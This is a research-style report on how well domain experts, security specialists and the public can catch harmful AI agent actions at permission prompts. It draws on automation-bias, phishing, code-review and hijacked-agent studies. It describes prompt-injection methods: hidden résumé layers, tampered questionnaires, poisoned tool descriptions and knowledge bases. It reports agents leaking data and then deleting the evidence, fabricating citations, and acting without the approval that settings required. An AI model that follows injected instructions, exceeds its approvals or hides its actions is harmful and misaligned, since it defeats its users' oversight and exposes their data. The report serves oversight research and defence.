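# What non-technical domain experts can and cannot verify when approving AI agent actions

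## What approving an agent's action asks of a person

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions in software, such as sending email, moving and deleting files, spending money and running commands. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, so many agents pause before them and display a permission prompt, a request to allow or deny one proposed action. The person who answers the prompt is the reviewer. The reviewer may be a programmer or a domain expert, someone skilled in a field such as medicine, law or accounting but without professional training in software or security.

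Consider an invented case. An accountant has told her agent to deal with the overnight email from clients. A few minutes later a box appears on her screen with an email address, the name of an attached file ("payroll Q3") and three buttons: allow, always allow, deny. To judge the request she would need to know

- whether the address belongs to the client or merely resembles the client's address;
- whether the person behind it may see payroll figures;
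- what the spreadsheet contains, including any sheets about other clients;
- whether the figures are right;
- why the agent proposes to send the file: because of her own request, or because of a sentence in one of the emails it has just read;
- what "always allow" would permit tomorrow.

The accountant knows the client's staff and would probably notice a payroll total that is off by a month's wages. A security specialist from outside the firm would not know the staff and would miss the error. But he would compare the address letter by letter with earlier ones and read the email that led to the request, which the accountant may not think to do.

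### Four kinds of failure

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives an example similar to the accountant's. A user asks an agent to answer the overnight email, and a message from an attacker leads the agent to look for the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. OpenAI compares the technique to phishing, with the AI model as the victim.

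Data exfiltration is the transfer of private data to someone who should not have it, such as sending the payroll file to a stranger. A prompt injection can cause it, but so can a mix-up, as when the agent picks the wrong person with the same surname from the address book. Overreach is an agent action that goes beyond what the user asked for, whether or not an attacker is involved. For example, an agent asked to answer emails might also delete a folder of old drafts. A subtle error is a mistake that looks plausible and triggers no visible failure, such as using last year's tax rate in a file that is otherwise correct and goes to the intended client.

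A reviewer would have to look in a different place to find each failure. The planted sentence is in an email that the accountant may never open, the wrong recipient is in the address line, and the old tax rate is in a cell of the attachment. Catching one kind of failure is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer would catch another.

Studies of reviewers often involve people other than domain experts, such as technical users and security specialists. Technical users work in software or IT but do not specialise in security, while security specialists find or stop attacks on computer systems for a living. A technical user can understand a command that erases a folder, which an accountant probably cannot. However, the technical user may not suspect that an attacker prompted the command.

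### How often agents ask

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed the public documentation of 21 agent products as of April 2026. In 15 of them, users approve or reject individual operations while the agent works. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as the folders an agent may access, and 14 let them write rules for the agent. None used what the survey calls intent anchoring, in which software checks each action against the user's original request without asking the user to make a security decision.

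Wang and colleagues think this reliance on people is justified. Requests are vague and leave out some of the facts that determine whether an action is acceptable, and a more capable model cannot supply facts that nobody gave it. In the invented case, "deal with the overnight email" doesn't specify whether payroll files may leave the office, and only the accountant knows what she meant. An AI model that judges another model's actions is also vulnerable to the same kind of injection.

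A product that offers user approval may still let its agent take some consequential actions without asking. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined the settings of five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Four relied on user approval at least some of the time. The exception was ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser. They found no way to set permissions for it, and it opened Gmail freely, although OpenAI had written in November 2025 that the agent asks for confirmation before sensitive steps such as completing a purchase. In Anthropic's Claude chatbot, they set the creation of email drafts to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft anyway. They reproduced this at least three times and attribute it to an automated reviewer, a separate AI model that allows, blocks or escalates an agent's actions. In Claude Cowork,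 a desktop agent, permission to delete files in a folder remained in force when they reopened an old session, contrary to the wording of the permission prompt.

Such gaps limit what any reviewer can do, however expert. If the agent sends the payroll file under a permission granted last week, the accountant doesn't get to decide whether to send it.

### Three conditions for catching a failure

Once a prompt appears, the reviewer can catch a harmful action if the evidence is on the screen, she knows enough to understand it, and she pays attention to it. If any of these is missing, she may still deny the action, but only by luck or because she denies many actions.

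Products differ widely in the evidence they display. According to Wang and colleagues, the default prompts of ChatGPT Actions and Manus, an agent that runs on its own cloud computer, give no context and leave the user "essentially guessing". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the raw command by default. The researchers judge that technical users can assess this text and non-technical users typically cannot, a view based on analysing the designs rather than on a user study. Some products add a sentence on why the action is risky, or show a file before and after the change. The fullest displays accompany file edits and whole plans, while approvals of single commands, which make up most of the prompts in daily use, come with the least information.

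The accountant could also get evidence by opening the spreadsheet or phoning the client to ask whether the address is genuine. The time and effort this takes is the verification cost. It matters because the agent is meant to save her time, and she will seldom make a check that takes as long as writing the email herself.

Domain experts only partly meet the knowledge condition. OpenAI advises users to check, before they confirm, that "any information being shared is appropriate to share in that context". An accountant can judge this well if she can see the information. OpenAI also advises checking that the action looks right. This is harder, because a competent attacker words his instructions so that the resulting action does look right. To detect the attack, she would have to know that text inside an email can steer the agent.

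Attention is the condition most easily overlooked. A reviewer may have all the evidence and knowledge she needs and still click "allow" on the fortieth prompt of the day without reading it. The remedy depends on which condition failed. Phishing training won't help a reviewer check a recipient's address that the prompt omits, and adding the address won't help if she has stopped reading the prompts.

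### Measuring a reviewer

The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer approves. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that she denies. A low miss rate proves little on its own, because she could miss nothing by denying every action, which would stop the agent from doing any work. Catching 60% of harmful actions is a good result if she denies only 5% of harmless ones, but if she denies 60% of those too, she is doing no better than chance.

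Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with telling signals from noise, combines the two shares into one measure of sensitivity, d′ (read "d prime"):

d′ = z(share of harmful actions denied) − z(share of harmless actions denied)

The function z converts a share into the point on a normal distribution below which that share falls, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is about −1.64. A reviewer who denies harmful and harmless actions equally often has a d′ of 0, whatever her catch rate. Her d′ is higher the more her denial rate for harmful actions exceeds her denial rate for harmless ones. It measures her ability to tell the actions apart separately from her general readiness to approve, which can shift with her mood, her workload or her employer's instructions.

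In an invented example, an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful. The reviewer denies 60% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.90. She stops six harmful actions and approves four. She also stops about 500 of the 9,990 harmless actions, so only about one in 84 of her denials is correct. The table compares her with two other invented reviewers, one with the same sensitivity but a stricter standard and one who denies actions at random.

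| Invented reviewer | Harmful actions denied | Harmless actions denied | d′ | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions stopped | Correct denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer above | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 4 | about 500 | 1 in 84 |
| Same sensitivity, stricter | 90% | 27% | 1.90 | 1 | about 2,700 | 1 in 300 |
| Denies at random | 60% | 60% | 0 | 4 | about 6,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The stricter reviewer lets only one harmful action through but blocks more than a quarter of the agent's legitimate work. Most of the difficulty comes from harmful actions being rare. For half of her denials to be correct, the first reviewer would have to cut her false alarms from 5% to 0.06% while still catching 60% of the harmful actions, which requires a d′ of about 3.5. The rarity of harm also makes simple accuracy misleading, because a person who approves all 10,000 actions without looking is right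 99.9% of the time, while the first reviewer is right only 95% of the time.

She will learn the same thing from experience. Nearly every denial turns out to be unnecessary and delays her work, while only about one approval in 2,400 is wrong, and that mistake may go unnoticed for months. The catch rate from an experiment in which, say, a third of the actions are harmful may therefore overstate how many harmful actions reviewers catch in practice, because people who see an attack every few minutes have reason to keep looking for the next one.

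### Attention when the machine is usually right

Research on human attention to automation is much older than AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating industrial processes may expand the problems with the human operator instead of eliminating them. The designer automates the routine work and leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, so she must step in at the hardest moments with skills she has rarely used. She also needs to know what state the process is in. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. By contrast, a permission prompt typically reaches the accountant while she is busy with something else.

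Watching for rare faults is difficult. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog summary of Bainbridge's paper, quotes her argument, based on vigilance experiments from around 1950, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Unlike a quiet dial, each permission prompt requires a response. That guards against drifting off, but it invites habituation, in which people pay less attention to a prompt they see repeatedly, as they do with browser security warnings.

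In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. They listed the operator's workload and the automation's reliability and consistency among the influences on monitoring. The bias in such decisions is called automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output in place of one's own checking. *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots in computerised cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, divided its effects into two types of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, she follows a wrong instruction from the system without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. Approving an agent's harmful action resembles a commission error.

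*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment that measured both. On a computer, 80 undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and responded when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate.

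The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these recommendations, or about 65%. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none. The aid still helped overall, as students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

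The experiment was designed to meet the first two of the three conditions. The contradicting gauge or map was on the same screen as the recommendation, and the students had just learned to read it. They also did not trust the aid blindly, since they estimated its reliability at about 82% when it was 94%. Skitka gives two possible explanations for the wrong responses. People may not have looked at the other instruments, or they may have looked and given the aid more weight. We cannot tell from the error counts alone which happened. The difference matters for designing a permission prompt, because a more prominent warning would help only a person who had not looked.

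Professional knowledge does not by itself prevent automation bias. Pilots have made the same error as the students in the laboratory, and in their own field. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco and the alert system falsely announced an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire. The percentages from these experiments should not be applied to permission prompts, because people can usually take their time to answer a prompt, while pilots must respond quickly to an engine fire, and the students had to attend to a joystick throughout.

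### The argument that agents weaken their own reviewers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this older research to agents and conclude that current designs damage the oversight they depend on. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from the user's double role. The accountant wants the email sent, but she is also supposed to stop it if something is wrong. After many approvals she stops paying close attention, which they call approval fatigue. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than she can read them, and an interface built around the agent's processing does little to help her follow it.

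They also expect longer use to erode skill. People who hand work to automation have fewer chances to gather evidence, weigh alternatives and practise the task. This loss would especially weaken a domain expert's reviewing, because knowledge of the field is her main advantage as a reviewer. An accountant who no longer prepares payrolls may stop noticing wrong ones. Mitchell and colleagues add that experts rely on AI too much particularly in matters slightly outside their expertise, such as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. An accountant deciding whether an email address is genuine is in a similar position.

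The most speculative part of the argument is that careless approvals could shape how agents are trained. Developers train models on human feedback and often evaluate deployed agents by signals such as how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads fluently, and developers count those approvals as success, training could favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make later reviewers even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not document a case of it.

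They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that she must authorise while a plan of many steps is already under way. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They concede that these tools are part of the answer, but point out that explanations can be wrong, can increase undeserved trust, and do nothing about fatigue over a long session.

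The claim about attention, the stronger half of the case, rests on decades of experiments with other kinds of automation. The paper's case for lasting loss of skill among people who supervise agents relies on research into other uses of AI, users' own reports and a study of brain activity during essay writing. None of these measured whether anyone approved a harmful action. Direct evidence is still limited. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a qualitative study of software developers, describes most earlier work as either conceptual or confined to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, and notes that research on how users oversee AI systems in practice is only beginning.

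## Security specialists and other people compared on phishing, warnings and vulnerable code

No study published by early December 2026 appears to compare security specialists with other people judging the same agent actions, though a few come close. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners about agent permissions. How closely they monitored an agent depended on the task's perceived risk, their trust in the agent, time and fatigue. *Are You Sure?* (2026) covers 303 people, some of them domain experts, who dealt with a compromised agent. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from more than 40,000 runs of a game about approving a coding agent's commands, but doesn't break them down by profession.

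The evidence on the specialists' advantage is therefore indirect and comes from tasks that resemble parts of the accountant's decision. Judging whether an email is genuine is similar to checking a recipient's address, and reviewing code for security flaws is similar to reading a command. Like the accountant, security analysts who sort network alerts face a long run of requests for attention, nearly all of them harmless. But someone who sorts emails in a laboratory loses nothing by calling one suspicious, whereas the accountant wants her email sent.

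### Phishing emails

*Investigating Gaze Behavior in Phishing Email Identification* (Pietrantonio, Botta and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 experts with 15 non-experts from two university campuses in Naples. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and had up to 20 seconds to look at each email before classifying it. The analysis covers 12 emails, seven of them phishing. The experts classified the emails more accurately and spent longer looking at the header, which contains the sender's address.

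It is hard to tell from this comparison how large a specialist's advantage is. Pietrantonio and colleagues counted as experts both people who dealt with phishing professionally and people with general knowledge of computer science, so the group may have included few security specialists. They also didn't publish hit rates or false alarm rates, so the experts may have caught many more phishing emails, or they may mainly have wrongly suspected fewer genuine ones.

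*The Geometry of Suspicion* (2026) summarises an earlier eye-tracking study by Pfeffel and colleagues with similar results. Experts in that study paid relatively more attention to the header and attachments, yet needed less time overall. Knowing where to look seems to be part of their advantage. The header can reveal a domain that differs from the real one by a single letter or has nothing to do with the supposed sender. People generally spend most of their viewing time on the body of the email, which the attacker can word as he likes.

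Looking at the right part of an email is not enough to recognise phishing. *The Geometry of Suspicion* reports an experiment in which 30 volunteers judged 106 emails, 32 of them suspicious, and took a 30-question test of cybersecurity knowledge. Those who knew more missed fewer suspicious emails, but their knowledge did not reliably predict their eye movements. Knowledge apparently helped them interpret an odd address once they had seen it. This fits a study by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which people looked longer at the sender area in phishing emails than in genuine ones, but the eye-tracking measures did not correlate with accuracy.

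Specialists also reason differently about what they notice. According to *An Overview of Phishing Victimization* (2022), which draws on work by Nthala and Wash, non-experts ask whether an email is relevant to them and why they received it, then start doing what it requests. Experts begin with much the same questions, but they look for discrepancies, recognise phishing as the explanation, and report or delete the email. An accountant who notices that a client is writing from a new address might conclude that the client has changed email provider, while a specialist would also consider phishing.

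Non-specialists do fairly well when they know some emails are fake. Participants in *It's the deceiver and the receiver* correctly judged about three in four of both the phishing and the genuine emails (a d′ of about 1.3). They chose to seek more information for only 8% of the phishing emails and 7% of the genuine ones.

People who do not expect an attack can do much worse. *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024) tested 115 students and university staff, who worked through an inbox without knowing that it contained phishing. An email that asked for credit card details deceived 30% of them. A fake invitation to a shared document deceived 70%, a request for university login details 82%, and an email that appeared to come from a known sender 88%. Participants who looked at the sender were less susceptible. The emails and participants differed from those in the previous experiment, so we cannot attribute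 the whole gap to the lack of a warning. Still, the result for the known sender is worrying for domain experts, because their work is largely doing what people they know ask them to do.

General technical skill seems to offer little protection against phishing at work. The security company F-Secure sent simulated phishing emails to employees of four organisations, more than 80,000 people according to ITPro's *IT staff fail phishing tests more often than non-technical workers*. Technical staff were at least as likely as others to fall for the emails and were no better at reporting them. F-Secure, which has a commercial interest in the subject, concluded that greater IT literacy does not reduce susceptibility. The technical staff worked in IT and in DevOps, which combines building and running software, and were not necessarily security specialists. The finding does not necessarily contradict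 the Naples experiment, where "experts" also included people with a general computing background. The Naples participants knew that their task was to find phishing, whereas the employees were busy with their jobs.

### Flaws in code

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change and decides whether to accept it. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) measured what happens when reviewers know that security matters. They gave 150 participants, most of them software engineers, 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two security flaws: it wrote a user's email address and unencrypted password to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break.

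Of the 33 participants who received no special instructions, one found the password in the log and seven found the outdated algorithm. Of the 41 who learned beforehand that the researchers were interested in security issues, 19 (46%) found the password and 25 (61%) found the algorithm. The paper describes participants who received security instructions, with or without a checklist, as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. Across both flaws, the detection rate was about 12% in the first group and 54% in the second.

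A sentence of instruction thus made a large difference to people whose skills had not changed. Many of those who did not receive the instruction said they had been thinking about other aspects of the code, and three said that finding the outdated algorithm was not their responsibility. One of the three assumed that "there would be some separate security assessment". However, according to *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), based on 10 interviews and 182 survey responses, most companies expect developers to ensure security during review without giving them security training.

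Braz and colleagues also gave some participants a 22-item security checklist and others a seven-item list chosen to fit the code. Neither list worked significantly better than the plain instruction. The counts cover only the flaws that participants found, so they do not show whether the instruction also made people object to harmless code more often.

While designing the experiment, the researchers asked two security engineers, with five and two years of professional experience, to review the code, and each found both flaws. The engineers knew that the review was about security, so the fair comparison is with the instructed developers, roughly half of whom found each flaw. Two people are far too few to estimate the size of the difference, and the researchers had deliberately chosen well-known flaws.

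*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), an earlier experiment by Braz and others, shows more clearly how much familiarity matters. The researchers gave 146 participants a code change with one security flaw. For 80 of them, the flaw allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone enters database commands where the program expects ordinary data. The other 66 received code that failed to check a quantity supplied by the user. Both programs make the same underlying mistake of trusting input that they should check, but 52 of the 80 participants (65%) found the SQL injection flaw, while only 14 of the 66 (21%) found the unchecked quantity.

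The researchers then told those who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, and invited them to look again.

| Flaw | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (80 participants) | 52 | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked quantity (66 participants) | 14 | 7 | 45 |

The warning helped nearly half of those who had missed the SQL injection flaw. Their problem was attention, since most of them said they had needed a reminder to focus on security. Only seven of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity found it on the second attempt, although they now knew there was a flaw. A warning just to be careful would therefore do little for an accountant who doesn't know what a dangerous command looks like.

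Developers who specialise in one kind of software can still miss its typical flaws. *Defying the Odds* (Andreina, Giesen and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 35 developers who worked with Solana, a blockchain platform whose programs, called smart contracts, can hold and transfer money. In a 90-minute session, the developers reviewed three files, each with a common type of security flaw. The researchers did not mention security. None of the developers found all the flaws, although they expressed confidence in dealing with them, and 83% were likely to release vulnerable code.

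But when Andreina and colleagues ran an automated analysis of 6,324 smart contracts in actual use, they found that only 14 (0.2%) contained one of the flaws that had given the developers the most trouble. They think a likely reason is Anchor, a set of programming tools that more than 88% of Solana contracts use and that performs some security checks automatically. If they are right, Anchor prevented mistakes that the reviewers would often have missed.

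### Warnings shown to the general public

Most people who see a security warning are neither developers nor specialists. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt used data from Chrome and Firefox to study responses to about 25 million warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of SSL warnings, which appear when the browser cannot confirm a secure connection to the right website. The blog tianpan.co (2026) quotes this figure in an argument that users learn to ignore agents' permission prompts. But the other rates in the study were much lower. Firefox users clicked through about a third of SSL warnings. For malware and phishing warnings, users clicked through about a quarter in Chrome and a tenth in Firefox.

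A click-through rate doesn't measure how often people miss real threats, because an SSL warning may result from a harmless mistake by the website's owner, in which case continuing does no harm. The figures show that members of the public often heed warnings, and that their response varies greatly with the type of warning and the browser. This is more encouraging for permission prompts than the 70.2% figure alone. But a browser interrupts people only when it has detected a possible problem, whereas many agents also ask before routine actions.

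The Android permission screens of the early 2010s were more like an agent's prompts, because they appeared before a user installed any app that requested permissions, safe or not. Felt and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and observed and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Most users neither paid attention to the permissions nor fully understood them, so making them read the screen would not have been enough. The "always allow" button on the accountant's screen presents a similar difficulty.

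### Security analysts and rare attacks

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks. Software raises alerts, and junior analysts, known as tier 1, decide which ones to pass to more experienced colleagues in tiers 2 and 3. These analysts are specialists whose main task is to tell harmful events from harmless ones, which is difficult because attacks are so rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

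*SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that investigate security incidents, estimates that human tier-2 analysts typically catch 85–90% of true attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms when working under time pressure with incomplete information. Those rates would give a d′ between about 1.6 and 2.1. The estimate is based on unspecified "SOC operational data", so it deserves less weight than an experiment.

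If an analyst at the top of both ranges judged every alert in a centre where one in 10,000 is real, she would raise more than 2,000 false alarms for each attack she caught. Junior analysts make the work manageable by dismissing most alerts before senior analysts see any, but the accountant has no colleague to filter out the harmless prompts.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how a high proportion of false alarms affects people. The analysis covers 51 participants from computing courses, computing mailing lists and an IT security office at a US university. They played junior analysts and judged 50 alerts about users who had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. Such logins may mean that someone has stolen a password, but they can also have an innocent cause, such as a private network that disguises the user's location.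 Participants could consult a guide with travel times and rules of thumb throughout. The share of false alerts was 50% in one group and 86% in the other.

Participants who saw mostly false alarms took about 40% longer than those for whom only half the alerts were false. They caught an average of 69% of the real threats, compared with 78% in the half-false group, but the difference was not statistically significant. A median of 33% of their escalations were correct, against 80% in the half-false group. The researchers suggest that seeing more real threats helped people learn to recognise false ones. However, most of the gap may exist because people who saw more false alarms had more opportunities to escalate one. Both groups judged about three-quarters of all alerts correctly, which implies that they wrongly escalated similar shares of the false ones, about 28% when half were false and 23%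 when most were.

The next table lists these results with the estimate for professional analysts and the results of the phishing experiment in which participants knew what to look for. The d′ values are approximations calculated from average rates. Because the tasks differ, the gaps between rows do not measure the effect of expertise.

| People and task | Threats caught | Harmless items flagged | d′ |
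|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in *It’s the deceiver and the receiver*, sorting emails | about 75% | about 25% | 1.3 |
| Students and IT volunteers, half of the alerts real | 78% | about 28% | 1.4 |
| Students and IT volunteers, one in seven alerts real | 69% | about 23% | 1.2 |
| Tier-2 analysts, as estimated in *SIR-Bench* | 85–90% | 20–30% | 1.6–2.1 |

If the estimate for analysts is roughly right, specialists are better at this kind of work but far from infallible. Their d′ would also be well below the value of about 3.5 that the hypothetical reviewer of 10,000 agent actions would need for half of her denials to be correct.

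An hour in a computer lab reveals little about fatigue over months, and one real alert in seven is still a high rate. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* cites work by Sawyer and Hancock in which people became worse at detecting malicious emails as these became rarer, but only when about 99% of the emails were harmless. Harmful agent actions are probably rarer still in ordinary office use. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the breach of the US retailer Target as an example of the danger. Security products had raised alerts about the attack, but these were missed among irrelevant ones.

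Working analysts can assess alerts more accurately when they follow a routine. In *'Give Me Structure'*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) had ten tier-1 analysts from a commercial centre in the Netherlands each assess 80 alerts from a pool of 200. Some followed a four-stage process that had them consider whether the alert was relevant, whether there were related alerts, what else the affected computer had been doing, and whether there was evidence of a successful attack. These analysts were 2.5 times as likely to reach an accurate assessment as colleagues who worked in their usual way.

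The checklists in the code review experiment, by contrast, had no measurable benefit over a plain instruction. This may be because they named possible problems, while the process specified which evidence analysts should collect. The size of the analysts' improvement is uncertain because there were only ten of them, all from one centre, and accuracy was measured against a senior colleague's judgement.

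### What a specialist could add to the accountant's decision

Specialist knowledge would help most with the technical parts of a permission prompt. Specialists know which part of an address identifies its owner, can often tell what a command will do, and understand access rights, which are easy even for programmers to get wrong. In the Solana experiment, for example, one flawed program checked that an item belonged to the seller's account but not that the seller had signed the transaction, so an attacker could accept an offer in the seller's name. A hijacked agent poses a similar problem because it uses the accountant's own account and permissions to carry out instructions she didn't give.

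Security knowledge is probably strongest for familiar attacks. The developers in the 2021 experiment recognised SQL injection far more often than the same mistake in a less familiar form. Security specialists may likewise need experience with prompt injection before they suspect it.

Knowledge of the workplace can matter more than general security expertise. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* summarises a study by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez in which people judged alerts about a simulated network. General expertise helped them detect attacks, but knowing the particular network affected the accuracy of their decisions more. The only developer who found the password in the error log without a security instruction worked at a bank that regularly warned its staff about card numbers in logs. The accountant has similar knowledge of her clients.

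Even an expert may not be paying attention, and expertise cannot replace evidence that is missing from the screen. The same paper reviews research on alarms, which found that operators who cannot check whether an alarm is genuine tend to comply with every alarm or ignore them all. If the accountant's prompt omitted the recipient's address, a security specialist could only advise her to find it before answering.

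## A study of 303 people whose AI assistant had been hijacked

Sorting emails or network alerts resembles only parts of the accountant's decision. In *Are You Sure?* (February 2026), Li and colleagues tested something closer to the whole decision. They had people work with an agent that was already under attack, then asked whether they had noticed anything. They built a test platform called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), with a chat window, an imitation webmail program and realistic documents such as PDF résumés.

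The 303 participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. About half used AI every day. The largest group, 119 people, worked in IT or other technical jobs. Another 53 worked in business or finance and 24 in healthcare, so the sample probably included some domain experts. In a survey beforehand, 97% said they trusted AI systems at least moderately to complete tasks accurately, and 76% said they often checked the output.

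### Nine tasks, each with something wrong

Participants spent 20 to 25 minutes on three tasks. Doing all nine would have taken more than two hours, so the researchers divided the tasks into three fixed sets.

| Set | Task | Source of the problem | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write cover letters | White text in a job advertisement | Spelled "University" as "Universität" |
| 1 | Choose the best job candidate | Invisible layer in a PDF résumé | Exaggerated that candidate's qualifications |
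| 1 | Choose transport for a trip | Doctored description of a ride-booking tool | Added $10 to a competitor's fare |
| 2 | Write a medical report | Hidden text in a patient's questionnaire | Reported a dangerously high depression score |
| 2 | Assess a candidate's code | Comment in the code | Misjudged the code's quality and security |
| 2 | Recommend a software package | Planted guide in the agent's knowledge base | Recommended a malicious package |
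| 3 | Book a health appointment and a flight | Poor separation between the two jobs | Mentioned recent heart surgery in the flight booking |
| 3 | Review and answer email | Message from an attacker | Sent out personal data, then deleted the evidence |
| 3 | Answer a question with citations | Malicious web page | Switched off its search tool and invented citations |

Most of these are prompt injections, but in the flight booking, the agent leaked the health information without any instruction from an attacker. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In trial runs before the study, the attacks on this model succeeded 98.9% of the time, so nearly every participant worked with an agent that had gone wrong.

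Each participant saw one of three warnings. The static disclaimer was a single notice at the start of the session. The persistent reminder put a small icon and a warning next to each of the agent's responses. The interrupting alert was a dialog box that appeared when the agent produced suspicious output, and participants had to acknowledge the alert before continuing. The study had no group without a warning, so the disclaimer group served as the baseline.

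The researchers counted participants as noticing a problem if they answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable. Participants counted as identifying the attack if they could also correctly describe how it worked.

### A tampered depression questionnaire

In the medical task, the agent had to write a report on a patient who had filled in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product in US sleep centers* explains the scoring. The patient answers nine questions about the past two weeks, each scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total ranges from 0 to 27. Totals of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe symptoms.

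Suppose a patient answers "several days" to five questions, "more than half the days" to one and "not at all" to the other three. The correct total is 7, which indicates mild symptoms. A hidden instruction in the PDF then leads the agent to report a total of 22, and a patient with mild symptoms appears to be severely depressed. (These numbers are invented, but the attack in the study worked in this way.)

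The reader of such a report can see the effect of the instruction but not the instruction itself. Anyone who opens the questionnaire can add up nine small numbers and find that the total is wrong, even if they have never heard of prompt injection. A doctor might not even need to add them up, because mild answers do not look like severe depression.

Yet participants noticed something in only 7.3% of cases. This is weak evidence about doctors. The researchers say they gave the set containing the medical task and two programming tasks to people with relevant backgrounds, but the whole sample included only 24 healthcare workers. If about a third of the participants did this set, healthcare workers made up at most a quarter of them, and some of those may not have been doctors. Many of the others may never have seen a PHQ-9.

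Participants rated this task's security problem as the most severe of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5. Li and colleagues also infer from this that people know which tasks are risky but don't act on that knowledge. The ratings are weak evidence for this. The severity question in the published questionnaire for the cover letter task begins by revealing that there was an attack. If the other questionnaires did the same, the ratings reflect what people thought after learning of the attack, which may differ from what they thought while working.

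The hiring task used a similar trick. Text in an invisible layer of one résumé credited the candidate with extensive experience in mathematics, which the job description listed as a priority. A careful recruiter could have checked the visible résumé and found no mention of this experience.

Some job applicants do hide text in their résumés. Nordqvist (2026), in *1% of resumes contain hidden prompts to trick AI hiring tools*, reports on a study that found hidden instructions in about 1% of some 200,000 résumés. A more detailed summary on a Japanese website, ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIをだます「就活ハック」の手口* (2026), gives the count as 2,030 of 196,682, but reports that more than nine in ten of these contained no direct command to an AI model. They contained hidden lists of real or invented skills and similar material meant to make the applicant look like a better match. A recruiter who had learned to look for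 suspicious commands would find nothing odd in such a list, even if she saw it. The study did not test whether the hidden text helped anyone get a job.

### How often people noticed

With the static disclaimer, participants noticed something unusual 8.6% of the time. The rate was 20.0% with the persistent reminder and 25.0% with the interrupting alert. Far fewer could explain what had happened. Participants identified the attack 2.7% of the time with the disclaimer and, it appears, 17.2% of the time with the alert. (One sentence in the paper calls both of these figures perception rates, but elsewhere 2.7% is the share who identified the attack.)

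The disclaimer failed partly because people overlooked it. Only 24% of those who received it noticed it at all.

The paper gives conflicting sizes for the three groups. The description of the method gives balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, assigned at random, but the results tables list 183, 60 and 60. The published percentages fit the second set, and only if they are percentages of tasks rather than people. At three tasks each, 183 people make 549 tasks, and 47 of 549 is 8.6%. Each group of 60 makes 180 tasks, and 36 and 45 of 180 are exactly 20.0% and 25.0%.

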